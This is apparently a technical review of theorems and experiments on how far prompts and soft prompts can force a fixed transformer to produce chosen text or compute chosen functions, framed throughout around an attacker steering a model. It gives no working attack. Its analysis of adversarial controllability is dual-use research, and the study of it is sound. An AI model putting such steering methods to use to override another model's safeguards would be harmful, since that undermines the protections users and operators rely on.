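The argument works for any continuous f, so safety training, which only changes the weights inside f, cannot remove surjectivity. It extends to sequences, where n input vectors produce n output vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is also surjective. The added x is essential, since Jiang and Haghtalab also show that for many choices of weights, attention on its own leaves a sizeable set of output vectors unreachable.

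To reach a token, a prompt must produce a final vector that has a higher dot product with that token's weight vector, w, than with any other token's. Jiang and Haghtalab note that if w has a higher dot product with itself than with any other token's weight vector, a long final vector in the direction of w makes the token nearly certain. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1), the first fails the condition because (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with the other. But the final vector (1, −3) still gives the first token the higher score, 1 against −1. The linear programme of Grivas and colleagues tests whether a suitable final vector exists.

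GPT-2 and many later models also normalise the final vector, a step that Jiang and Haghtalab leave out of their formula for a transformer. Normalisation limits the vector's length and therefore how close a token's probability can get to 1, even if the attacker can choose the vector's direction freely.

### One pass through the network and generated text

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 sequences of random words, between 2 and 50 words long. For each of the 45 texts, they used gradient descent to search for input vectors, one position at a time, until the last layer gave the right token at every position. The search succeeded for all of them. Since GPT-2 was trained before the articles were published, the experiment also shows that a model's ability to output a text is not always evidence that it learned the text.

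In this experiment, the attacker freely chose one vector for each output token, and each token came from its own position. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, needed only two learned vectors to obtain hundreds of correct tokens in one pass.

In a chatbot, by contrast, the attacker chooses only the prompt, because each later input is a token that the model has just produced. The m vectors of the prompt must therefore determine all n tokens of the answer. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to this setting, or to attackers who can submit only tokens.

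They also prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified form of generation, in which the program feeds the output vector itself back into the network. Each block moves a vector by a limited distance, so the whole network moves it by at most some fixed distance C. If the first output vector, b1, is the next input, the second output vector must lie within C of b1, so no prompt of any length can produce two consecutive output vectors further apart than that. Real models instead feed back a token, which discards everything else about b1, so the proof does not rule out any pair of tokens.

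The surjectivity theorem also assumes real numbers, whereas computers round. For a single pass with one vector per output token, rounding still leaves enough possible inputs for every text to have its own. A vector of 768 coordinates, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 65,536^768 different values, far more than there are tokens in any vocabulary. But when a few vectors have to determine a much longer text, there can be more possible texts than inputs, and some texts then have no input that produces them.

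### How many texts a soft prompt can select

An attacker who uses soft prompts can choose from more than |V|^m inputs. Meyer and colleagues therefore count the soft prompts that the model can distinguish at a numerical precision ε. They call a token sequence *accessible* if greedy decoding produces it from some soft prompt of m vectors and from every soft prompt within ε/2 of that one in every coordinate. Let d be the number of coordinates in a vector and r the largest absolute value a coordinate can have.

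A soft prompt then corresponds to a point in a space of dm dimensions, and the points within ε/2 of it form a small cube with side ε. The cubes of two different sequences cannot overlap, because a soft prompt in the overlap would have two greedy outputs. All the cubes fit inside a large cube with side 2r + ε. Comparing volumes, the number of accessible sequences is at most

(2r + ε)^(dm) / ε^(dm) = (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm).

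When r = 1 and ε = 0.5, this gives 5^2 = 25 sequences for one vector with two coordinates and at most 625 for two such vectors.

Once |V|^n exceeds this number, some strings of n tokens are inaccessible. That happens when

n > m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln |V|.

The threshold is proportional to the number of vectors. Past it, the largest possible share of accessible strings falls by a factor of |V| with each additional token. Below it, the theorem is consistent with every string being accessible, but does not show that any particular string is.

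For Pythia-160M, a small open model, Meyer and colleagues use d = 768, r = 63.62, ε = 2^−10 and a vocabulary of 50,304. Each coordinate then has about 130,000 distinguishable values, which is more than the number of tokens, so the bound allows slightly more than one output token per coordinate, or about 836 per vector. Counting bits gives a slightly smaller limit of about 787 output tokens per vector if each coordinate is a 16-bit number, which has at most 65,536 values. The bit-counting limit is also the smaller of the two for five of the other six models in their comparison.

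Real tokens are a tiny selection from all possible vectors, so for them the packing bound is true but very weak. The possibilities compare as follows, for a vocabulary of 50,000:

| Attacker chooses | How the text comes out | Upper limit on different texts of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| n vectors of real numbers | One pass | 50,000^n, which is all of them |
| m vectors of real numbers | Token by token | No limit from counting |
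| m vectors of limited precision | Token by token | (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) |
| m real tokens | Token by token | 50,000^m |

The two limits for token-by-token output hold for any decoder that gives each prompt one fixed output. Meyer and colleagues also apply the earlier rule, that greedy decoding finds any string with a probability above one half, to decoders other than plain sampling. The rule fails for beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and may always return a string that greedy decoding would not produce. In their introduction, they also claim that no inference strategy can produce the inaccessible sequences. Plain sampling is a counterexample because it can produce any finite string.

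### Measured limits for soft prompts

To test the linear threshold, Meyer and colleagues used a procedure from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues' *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the soft prompt by gradient descent to make a chosen text as likely as possible. Meyer and colleagues tried soft prompts of one to five vectors, with 20 target texts for each combination of prompt length and target length. The targets were either passages from PG19, a collection of books, or random tokens. A trial counted as a success only if greedy decoding reproduced the whole target.

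For a given number of vectors, nearly all targets were accessible up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate fell quickly. Meyer and colleagues recorded the length at which half of the targets succeeded. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, with an R² of 0.999 for book passages and 0.995 for random tokens, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Each line was fitted to only five points. At every number of vectors, book passages were accessible at greater lengths than random tokens.

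The table below compares the results for book passages with the theory. The ratios come from Meyer and colleagues, and the numbers of tokens per vector follow from those ratios and the model constants they list.

| Model | Simple upper bound, tokens per vector | Measured, tokens per vector | Ratio of simple bound to measurement | Ratio with the tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 840 | 90 | 9.24 | 6.66 |
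| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 110 | 9.79 | 5.99 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,230 | 290 | 7.77 | 4.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1,000 | 70 | 14.1 | 7.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.82 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1,970 | 140 | 14.3 | 10.71 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 510 | 45 | 11.52 | 8.79 |

The paper's abstract describes the bound as tight up to a factor of less than 10, but the ratios range from 4.56 to 20.4. The simple bound is more than ten times too high for four of the seven models, and the tightest version is still more than ten times too high for two. The tightest version takes into account that final vectors occupy only part of the available space and that some tokens are the most likely choice in much more of it than others. In the larger Qwen model, a single token is the most likely choice in an estimated 81% of the volume. This version also treats successive tokens as independent, so it is more an estimate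 than a proven limit.

The drop in success also comes at lengths where the theorem rules out no strings, so the theorem does not explain it. For Pythia-160M, half of the book passages fail at about 90 tokens per vector, while the bound rules out nothing below 836. Either these models can use only a fraction of the information in a vector, or the search misses vectors that would work.

There is evidence for both explanations. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the target one token at a time, continuing only when a single vector reproduced all of it. With a four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, they reached an average of 214 tokens. When they confined the vector to a subspace with 32 adjustable coordinates, which changes the course of the optimisation, the average rose to 697. The model and the source of the texts were the same, so the ordinary search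 must have missed many suitable vectors.

Tarasov and colleagues also cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, briefly trained them further, and measured how much one vector could store. Capacity rose with both the number of layers and the width of the vectors. The packing bound has no term for the number of layers, so it probably leaves out something that limits real models.

The results also depend on how success is measured. Kuratov and colleagues fitted up to 1,568 tokens into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, but they counted a token as correct if the model predicted it from the true preceding tokens. An attacker needs the model to continue from its own output, where one early mistake can make all the later tokens wrong. In a comparison by Tarasov and colleagues, vectors for 1,568 tokens were 99.96% accurate with the true preceding tokens but only 40.44% accurate in greedy generation.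 Their own method, which requires perfect reproduction, reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens with the same model.

### Bits in the prompt and bits in the output

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had found a similar linear relationship earlier. In these experiments, the attacker changes the vectors of the first a tokens in a random context and tries to make the model continue with t random tokens. The longest continuation that succeeds half the time is

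t_max = κa,

where κ depends on the model. It was about 24 tokens per vector for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion. Changing only a fraction of the coordinates reduced the reach in the same proportion. When one change had to produce different targets in n contexts at once, the reach in each context fell to about 1/n.

Fort explains these numbers by comparing the information in the input and the output. A vector of d coordinates with p bits each contains dp bits, and specifying one token takes log2|V| bits, or about 15.6 for these models. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is therefore

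χ = dp / (κ log2|V|).

The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia has vectors of 2,048 coordinates with 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. One vector controls about 128 tokens, or about 2,000 bits, so χ, the ratio of these two bit counts, is about 16. If every input bit counted, χ would be 1, which is the limit from counting 16-bit numbers, so χ shows how far the measured reach falls short of that limit. It was between 15 and 25 for the five Pythia models. Fort describes χ as remarkably constant at about 16 to 25, but it reached 49 for Phi-1, a Microsoft model.

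Most of the difference between random tokens and book text also disappears when it is measured in bits. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, Tarasov and colleagues could reproduce an average of 430 tokens of book text from one vector, more than three times Fort's figure for random tokens. But the model could already predict much of the book text without the vector, so the vector had to supply only about 1,640 bits for the whole passage, or 3.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a random token. One vector therefore controlled between 1,600 and 2,000 bits in both experiments, although the targets and search methods were different.

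Fort also compared vectors with real tokens, using the 70-million-parameter Pythia. A search that replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context needed about eight replacements to control each target token, while one vector could control about 24 target tokens. One vector was therefore as effective as nearly 200 replaced tokens. But a vector contained about 525 times as many bits as a token, so tokens were more effective per bit. Fort puts the difference at less than a factor of two, though these rounded figures suggest a factor closer to three.

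The number of possible prompts limits how well any search can do on random targets. Prompts of m tokens can produce at most one in 50,000 of the strings of m + 1 tokens, so an attacker needs at least about one prompt token per target token to succeed half the time. Fort's search needed eight prompt tokens per target token, but it chose them one position at a time without revising earlier choices, so a better search might need fewer.

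Predictable text takes less information to specify, so a prompt of the same length can select a longer passage. Ten prompt tokens contain about 156 bits. If each token of book text takes 3.8 bits, as in the Pythia experiment, those ten tokens can select a passage of roughly 40 tokens. This is a rough ceiling for typical book text, and a search over real prompts might reach much less. Passages the model has memorised can be far longer, because they take very little information to reproduce.

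### Prompts of unlimited length

All these limits grow with the length of the prompt. To show that a transformer has only finitely many outputs even when prompts can be arbitrarily long, Meyer and colleagues must also assume that all prompts fall into finitely many groups of nearby prompts, and that the model behaves identically within each group. They describe each prompt by the proportions in which different vectors occur in it, and measure how near two prompts are by Wasserstein distance. For prompts of equal length, this is a kind of average of how far the vectors in one prompt have to move to match those in the other.

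Changing one vector in an average of a million barely affects the average, so a single token should hardly ever matter in a very long prompt. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion does not follow from the limited precision of the individual numbers.

The assumption also fits poorly with how transformers predict the next token. The prediction comes from the last position, and the added x in each block carries the last token's own vector to that position. Replacing only the last token can therefore change the prediction however long the prompt is, even though the Wasserstein distance between two long prompts that differ only in that token is tiny. Meyer and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, that duplicating or deleting a small enough fraction of the tokens does not affect the model's output, and consider it trivially true for 0.001% of them. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens,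 0.001% is one token, and deleting the last one often changes the prediction.

The proof has another gap. Writing a prompt out twice leaves the proportions unchanged, so under the assumption both versions must produce the same first output token. But their later outputs can differ, because each new token makes up a larger share of the shorter version. The proof counts only the prompts that the model can distinguish at the start, so it doesn't account for these later differences. The claim of a finite total for prompts of any length is therefore much less secure than the bound for a fixed number of vectors.

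The published formulas are also inconsistent. The theorem limits the number of accessible sequences to

(e + e(2r)^q / ε^q)^((1 + 2r/ε)^d),

where q selects a version of the Wasserstein distance. The corollary that converts this number into a threshold length has 4r instead of 2r in the exponent. The lemma from which both follow gives 8r when applied at precision ε, and the same replacement in the base. With 768 coordinates, each doubling multiplies the exponent by about 10^231. All three versions are finite, so the discrepancy does not affect the qualitative claim. But none has any practical use as a limit, since for Pythia-160M even the smallest version gives a threshold length with more than 3,900 digits.

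Meyer and colleagues tested this part of the theory with a copying task, because searching for long soft prompts takes too much computation. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. They interpret this as a sign that every transformer has a limit that does not depend on the length of the prompt.

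The models had trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens, so they may have failed because they had not learned to copy longer ones. The limit in the theorem cannot explain the failures, because they occurred within the models' ordinary context windows. Each trial also tested only one prompt per target, so a string that a model failed to copy may still be its greedy output for some other prompt.

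## Prompts that make a fixed model compute a chosen function

Even if every output had a prompt that produced it, an attacker would still need a new prompt for each output. An attacker who plants instructions at the start of a conversation needs one text that makes the model give the wanted answer to every later question, including questions the attacker has never seen. The target is then a function from questions to answers rather than a single string.

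Write G(p, x) for the greedy output of a model G when the prompt p comes before a query x. The prompt makes G compute the function f if

G(p, x) = f(x) for every query x in the domain of f.

If the model samples its output, the condition becomes P(f(x) | p, x) ≥ θ for every x. When f outputs real numbers or vectors, theorems usually require only that G(p, x) be within some error ε of f(x), either for every x or on average over x.

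An attacker who can get any chosen answer to any single query can't necessarily make the model compute any chosen function. Suppose the only queries are 0 and 1, and the attacker has two prompts, one that makes the model always answer 0 and one that makes it always answer 1. The attacker can get either answer to either query. But neither prompt makes the answer depend on the query, as swapping 0 and 1 would require, so the attacker can make the model compute only two of the four possible functions.

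Full control over functions means that for every function f there is a prompt that makes the model output f(x) for every query x. Most of the theorems below prove that at least one transformer has this property, but that transformer may be very different from any model in use.

### Running a program written in the prompt

The most general result concerns computable functions, meaning those that some program can compute given enough time and memory. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer can compute any computable function f on strings of 0s and 1s when given the right prompt. The prompt consists of ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 23, and the same prompt works for every input to f, whatever its length.

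Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such a transformer follows fairly easily from older results. Transformers can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and some Turing machines can run any program they receive as input. They add a simple explicit construction, which also shows how many tokens and how much numerical precision the transformer needs.

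The construction starts from a small programming language. Its programs use two tapes, A and B. Each tape is an endless row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a head that marks the current cell. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write 0 or 1 in the current cell, jump to another instruction if the cell contains a particular digit, or halt.

The prompt lists the program's instructions in order. Each move and write instruction has its own token, and so does the halt instruction. A separate token for every possible jump would make the vocabulary infinite, so a jump takes several tokens: one for its condition, then a plus sign for each instruction it jumps forward or a minus sign for each it jumps back, and finally @.

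The query also consists of instructions. A fixed converter turns the input into the moves and writes that would put it on tape A, followed by a jump to the program's first instruction. Each input bit occupies two cells, 10 for a 0 and 11 for a 1, so that the program can distinguish an input of 0 from blank cells.

The transformer then runs the program by generating tokens that record each step. This record is its only memory of the tapes. A head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, and the current cell contains whatever the program last wrote there, or 0 if it has written nothing. When the transformer reaches the halt instruction, it writes the answer between two marker tokens, where a fixed procedure can read it.

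Counting moves requires a sum, but attention computes averages. If s is the running total at position i, with positions numbered from zero, attention can compute s/(i + 1) and 1/(i + 1). Treating these two numbers as a vector and rescaling it to length 1 removes the common factor, so the result depends only on s. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if their totals are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find earlier positions with the same total.

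The following program reverses a one-bit input. The input occupies two cells of tape A, and the program only has to change the second.

| Number | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move right on tape A | AR |
| 1 | If the cell contains 1, go to 4 | A? + + + @ |
| 2 | Write 1 | A1 |
| 3 | If the cell contains 1, go to 5 | A? + + @ |
| 4 | Write 0 | A0 |
| 5 | Halt | # |

With a start token and an end token, the prompt has 15 tokens. For the input 1, the transformer writes AR, finds a 1 in the cell and records the jump as = + + + @. It then writes A0, halts and answers 0. For the input 0, it writes AR, then / because the condition fails, and then A1. The cell now contains 1, so the transformer records the jump to the end as = + + @, halts and answers 1.

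Since the answers are exact, the length of the prompt depends only on the program. A jump across k instructions takes k + 2 tokens, so a program with s instructions may need a prompt on the order of s² tokens. If a two-tape Turing machine computes f in t steps, the number of tokens the transformer generates grows in proportion to t. For machines with more tapes, it grows at most in proportion to t log t.

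The intermediate tokens are essential. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without them cannot even compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). The converter could not compute every computable function itself, because it runs in time proportional to the length of the input and some of these functions take longer.

The proof assumes greedy decoding, unlimited context and simplified attention that puts all its weight on the positions with the highest score. It also assumes exact arithmetic, although Qiu and colleagues show that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough. In a text of I tokens, the transformer may have to distinguish scores that differ by only on the order of 1/I⁵. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes about 50 bits to resolve, so 16-bit numbers would be too coarse.

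### Storing a function in a soft prompt

For functions on vectors, the theorems use soft prompts. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) consider functions that map m vectors of d coordinates to m vectors of the same size, with all coordinates between 0 and 1. The functions must be Lipschitz with a given constant L, which means that changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. They prove that for every error ε > 0, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function in this class with an average error of at most ε, using a different soft prompt of the same length for each function. The transformer is built for the chosen ε, so greater accuracy requires a different transformer and a longer prompt.

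Wang and colleagues round every coordinate to a grid with spacing δ. This leaves (1/δ)^(dm) possible inputs and a finite list of functions from grid points to grid points. The prompt is an index into this list, and the transformer returns the value of the selected function on the input.

If the input and output are single numbers and δ is 1/4, there are four possible inputs and 4⁴ = 256 functions. Four prompt entries with four possible values each are just enough to give each function its own prompt, so the prompt is as long as a complete table of answers. In general, the same count gives m × (1/δ)^(dm) prompt vectors. With m = 2 vectors of d = 2 coordinates each and δ = 0.1, this is 20,000 prompt vectors, and halving δ multiplies that number by 16.

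A prompt can be much shorter if it contains a method instead of a table. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) constructs a seven-layer transformer that runs a second neural network described in the prompt. Each layer of the second network multiplies a vector z by a matrix W, which can always be written as a sum of terms vuᵀ. The prompt contains u and v for each term. The transformer multiplies each v by the dot product of its u with z, then adds the results to get Wz. It generates one new vector for each layer of the second network. A network of three layers with ten terms each therefore takes a prompt of 60 vectors and three generation steps.

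Nakada and colleagues then use known results about ordinary neural networks to work out the prompt length for smooth functions. For functions of p variables with β bounded derivatives, they prove that about ε^(−p/(2β)) prompt vectors, up to logarithmic factors, keep the error below a constant times ε for every input. With four variables and two derivatives, halving the error roughly doubles the prompt length. The same transformer works at every accuracy, but in this example the proof requires word vectors with at least 176,257 coordinates. The transformer also feeds whole vectors back into itself instead of tokens, and each prompt vector needs a label for the layer it belongs to.

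Both of these soft-prompt results cover only transformers designed for the purpose. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) instead use a single layer of softmax attention, with random weights in the layer and in the maps into and out of it. With probability 1 over these weights, soft prompts can make the model approximate every function in the class the paper considers.

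Their method is kernel regression, which estimates f(x) from known values y₁, …, yₙ at sample points x₁, …, xₙ. It takes a weighted average of these values, with weights

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where h sets how quickly the influence of a sample falls with distance. If f is 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, for example, and h is 0.5, the estimate at x = 0.25 is about 2.7.

Softmax attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights, so each prompt vector can represent one sample. If the query has D coordinates, a prompt vector must satisfy D + 2 linear equations, D + 1 to set its attention score and one to set its value. With random weights, these equations are almost surely solvable if the prompt vectors have at least D + 2 coordinates. The query itself also adds an unwanted term to the layer's output, which becomes negligible when all the prompt vectors have much higher scores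 than the query.

The theorem covers Hölder functions, whose output changes by at most a constant times d^α, where d is the distance between inputs and α ≤ 1. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension q, the mean squared error falls roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+q)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Hsu and Lai tested a smooth function on a sphere, where α = 1 and q = 2, and the errors were consistent with the predicted n^(−1/2). In the fully random version, gradient descent failed to find useful prompts, probably because of numerical problems, but their formula gave prompts that worked, so the failed search did not mean that none existed.

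The prompt in this construction contains samples of the function, so the attacker must already know many of its values, and the model only supplies the rest.

| Functions | Transformer | Prompt | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable, no error | Built once for all functions | Tokens | Up to the order of s² for s instructions |
| Lipschitz, average error ε | Built for each ε | Soft | m × (1/δ)^(dm), where δ shrinks with ε |
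| β derivatives, worst-case error of order ε | Built once for each vector size | Soft | ε^(−p/(2β)) |
| Hölder, root-mean-square error ε | Random | Soft | ε^(−(2 + q/α)) |

### Examples that no soft prompt can fit

*Prompt tuning* adapts a model to a task by adjusting a soft prompt without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues prove three limits on what prompt tuning can achieve. Like any limits on soft prompts, these also apply to prompts made of real tokens.

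For a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, they construct two examples that no prompt of any length can make the layer fit at once. The queries in both examples end in the same vector, x₀, but begin differently. As in the theorem of Bhargava and colleagues, attention at x₀ mixes a contribution from the query with one from the prompt. Since both examples use the same prompt and the same x₀, the prompt's contribution has the same direction in both, and only its share of the mix can change.

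Suppose the query contributes a vector pointing north in the first example and south in the second, while the correct results point east and west. The prompt would have to pull the result east in the first example and west in the second, which is impossible. In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error. Adjusting the weights of the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately after attention, brought the error almost to zero.

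This is consistent with the result of Hsu and Lai, even though their transformer also has only one attention layer. Each query in their setup is a single vector, so two different queries never end in the same vector.

The second limit is on prompt length. For any single layer whose vectors have d coordinates and any n < d, there is a set of n examples that no prompt shorter than n vectors can fit.

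The third limit applies to transformers with several layers. Wang and colleagues show that if the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer have Lipschitz constants below 1, the transformer is invertible, so different inputs always give different output vectors. No prompt can then make two queries produce exactly the same output vector, though they can still produce the same token. The bound on the attention part's constant rises with the size of the prompt vectors, so the limit may not apply when the vectors are large enough. When Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for LLaMA-7B, the size of its vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off. This fits their explanation but does not show that invertibility limited prompts with smaller vectors.

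### Universal control and finite numbers of prompts

At a fixed length and precision there are only finitely many prompts, and each makes a given model compute one function, so prompting can make the model compute only finitely many functions. This limit doesn't apply to the universality theorems, in which the length or the precision can grow. In the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, every computable function has a finite prompt, but no single prompt length is enough for all of them.

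A counting argument shows how quickly the required prompt length can grow with input length. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign a yes or no to every ten-bit input. If prompts are written with a vocabulary of 23 tokens, at least one of these functions needs a prompt of 227 tokens or more. For twenty-bit inputs, at least one function needs about 232,000 tokens. Most functions follow no short rule, so a prompt for one of them has to contain about as much information as a list of its answers.

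Nakada and colleagues show that 2,592 prompt vectors are enough to approximate every continuous function of one variable to any accuracy if they replace the activation function in the transformer's first layer with a special one. This requires coordinates of unlimited precision. Rounding them to 16 bits would again leave finitely many prompts, which would limit the accuracy.

Meyer and colleagues claim that a transformer has finitely many outputs even for prompts of unlimited length. Precision also explains why Qiu and colleagues do not contradict this claim. Meyer and colleagues assume fixed precision, whereas the transformer of Qiu and colleagues needs more bits as the text gets longer.

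The limit on the number of outputs still holds for each query, but a single prompt can produce infinitely many outputs across all queries. For example, a program that copies its input gives a different output for every query.

### From one transformer to a deployed model

These theorems show that some transformer can compute every computable function when suitably prompted. Applying this result to a particular chatbot requires a further premise, which the theorems don't establish, that the chatbot's own weights make it run programs written in its prompt.

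Some transformers cannot be prompted to compute a chosen function. For example, if the last layer ignores its input and always gives the word "yes" the highest score, no prompt can make the model compute anything except a constant. The surjectivity theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab holds for whatever weights training produces, but Qiu and colleagues chose their weights by hand and do not show that training on ordinary text leads to similar ones. Hsu and Lai point out this gap in earlier universality results for soft prompts. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, likewise warn that universality results often establish only existence and leave open whether a model can learn the required behaviour.

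The theorem for random weights comes closer to supplying the premise. It relies on a certain matrix having full rank, which one could also check for trained weights. But the theorem requires soft prompts and covers only one attention layer, without the feed-forward parts, normalisation and further layers of a deployed model. Hsu and Lai consider it an open question whether the result would still hold with those components added.

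Experiments on deployed models could help, but they would have to test directly whether a model runs a network encoded in its prompt. Nakada and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.8 and 4.5 percentage points higher on three sets of mathematics questions when the worked examples in their prompts were long rather than short. This is compatible with their theory, but it does not show that either model runs such a network, because the longer examples may have been more informative.

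A direct test would give the model many programs in its prompt and check its answers on new inputs. High accuracy on short programs would not show that the model can run long ones, because errors accumulate. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes 1,000 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. A model might also be able to follow a program but refuse because of its training. The theorems leave open whether deployed models are programmable, and these difficulties don't show that they aren't.

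Even a model that ran every program perfectly would not give the attacker everything they might want. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues contains no knowledge of the world, so any facts the answer depends on must come from the prompt or the query. Spreadsheets and web browsers can also run arbitrary programs, but that does not make them sources of dangerous information. An attacker who wants information they do not already have depends on which of the model's own knowledge a prompt can bring out, and computational universality does not establish that.

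## Control when prompts must be meaningful sentences

Most of the results so far allow prompts that no person would write. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto and colleagues consider only sentences that someone might have written, and treat all sentences with the same meaning as one. They conclude that a well-trained model is controllable within this smaller space, which means that every meaning has some prompt that almost certainly leads the model to it. The conclusion depends on an untested assumption, and one of the two theorems behind it is false as stated.

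### Meanings as classes of sentences

Sorting sentences by meaning requires a function φ, called the discriminant, which gives each complete sentence a list of scores. Two sentences are equivalent if they fall into the same class, for example because their highest scores are in the same position in the list. A *meaning* is an equivalence class, the set of all sentences equivalent to a given one, and these sentences need not share any words.

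The classes come from human judgement. Soatto and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict the next token cannot assign meanings, because no token follows the end of a sentence. Further training on human ratings can teach it to score complete sentences. The classes may be as broad as "toxic" and "not toxic", and they are unreliable where the raters disagree.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has just invited a user in. It has six possible replies to the next message, of which three mean that the shop is open and three mean that it is closed.

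| Reply | Meaning | Probability after "Are you sure?" | Probability after "It's past six, and you close at six." |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can come in now. | Open | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| We are still serving. | Open | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| The door is unlocked. | Open | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The shop is closed. | Closed | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Come back tomorrow. | Closed | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| We have shut for the day. | Closed | 0.02 | 0.20 |

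The message about closing time moves the chatbot from "open" to "closed" with probability 0.95, although no single reply has a probability above 0.45. At a success threshold of 0.9, the user controls the meaning of the reply but not its wording.

Grouping sentences by meaning also removes an obstacle to control. There are too few ten-token prompts to reach more than a tiny share of all twelve-token strings. But if those strings fall into a thousand meanings, there are more than enough prompts for each meaning to have its own, so prompts may be able to reach every meaning even though they can't reach every string.

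For meanings to work as states of a system, however, paraphrases must have the same effect. The definition doesn't guarantee, for example, that "You close at six and it's already half past" also leads to "closed". Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, instead represent a text by the probability the model assigns to every possible continuation. They estimate the distance between two texts from 10 to 20 sampled continuations of each. If two texts give every continuation the same probability, the model also responds identically to any message that follows them, so texts with the same meaning in this sense have the same effect.

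But different sentences rarely agree exactly. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) faces the same difficulty, because it defines sentences as sharing a meaning only if the model maps them to the same vector. If nearly every sentence has its own meaning, controlling meanings is about as hard as controlling exact wording.

### Meaningful sentences and well-trained models

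Soatto and colleagues count a sentence as meaningful if it can be built by joining, cutting and completing segments of text found on the Internet. The sentence doesn't have to be true or sensible. Each segment must be longer than a single token, since otherwise every sequence would qualify, but they don't say how much longer. The definition also depends on what people post, so a string of gibberish becomes meaningful once someone publishes it as an example of a successful attack.

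A model is *well-trained* if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it generates with probability at least θ is meaningful. Every model meets this definition as written, because one can choose θ so high that no sentence reaches it. Under the paper's verbal description, which is much stronger, a well-trained model generates all meaningful sentences with high probability. That is impossible, because after any one prompt at most 1/θ sentences can have a probability of θ or more. The intended idea is probably that the model puts most of its probability on meaningful text, as current models do in ordinary use.

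Controllability requires that, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to one in a limited number of steps. In the first version of the definition, this input is a single token. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could then produce at most 50,000 sentences with near certainty, far fewer than the number of meaningful sentences. Soatto and colleagues go on to allow longer starting inputs and then whole conversations.

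### A conversation as a sliding window

The state of their system is the last C tokens of text, where C is the context length, so each new token pushes out the oldest one. In the model of Bhargava and colleagues, the state keeps growing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations inside the network as the state and follows them from layer to layer instead of from token to token.

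In a chatbot, the model and the user take turns. The mathematics simplifies each turn to one token. If the current window is x1, …, xC, the window after a full round is

x3, …, xC, f(x), u,

where f(x) is the chatbot's token and u is the user's. The theorems treat f as a fixed function and leave out the randomness of sampling. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if, from any window, the user can eventually produce a window that ends in any chosen sequence of ℓ tokens. About half of these are the user's own, so the difficulty lies in the chatbot's half.

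The necessary condition follows from the state of the window one round earlier. The last two of the ℓ tokens wanted are f(x) and u, so the other ℓ − 2 must already be at the end of that window. With those ℓ − 2 tokens fixed, the user can get any chosen reply token only if some choice of the earlier C − ℓ + 2 tokens produces it. So f must be surjective in the earlier tokens for every choice of the fixed ones.

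This requirement is mild for short endings but severe for long ones. Controlling a whole window of 1,000 tokens would require that changing only the two oldest tokens could turn the next reply token into any token in the vocabulary, whatever the other 998 were. A useful chatbot is very unlikely to behave like this.

The sufficient condition concerns a single user token, at position C − ℓ + 2 if ℓ is even and C − ℓ + 1 if it is odd. With all other tokens fixed, f must be a bijection in this token, meaning that each value of the token gives a different reply and every reply occurs. The condition works for ℓ = 2, because the user can pick the token that produces the wanted reply and then add the final token. But real chatbots are unlikely to meet the condition, since "yes" and "yeah" will often get the same reply.

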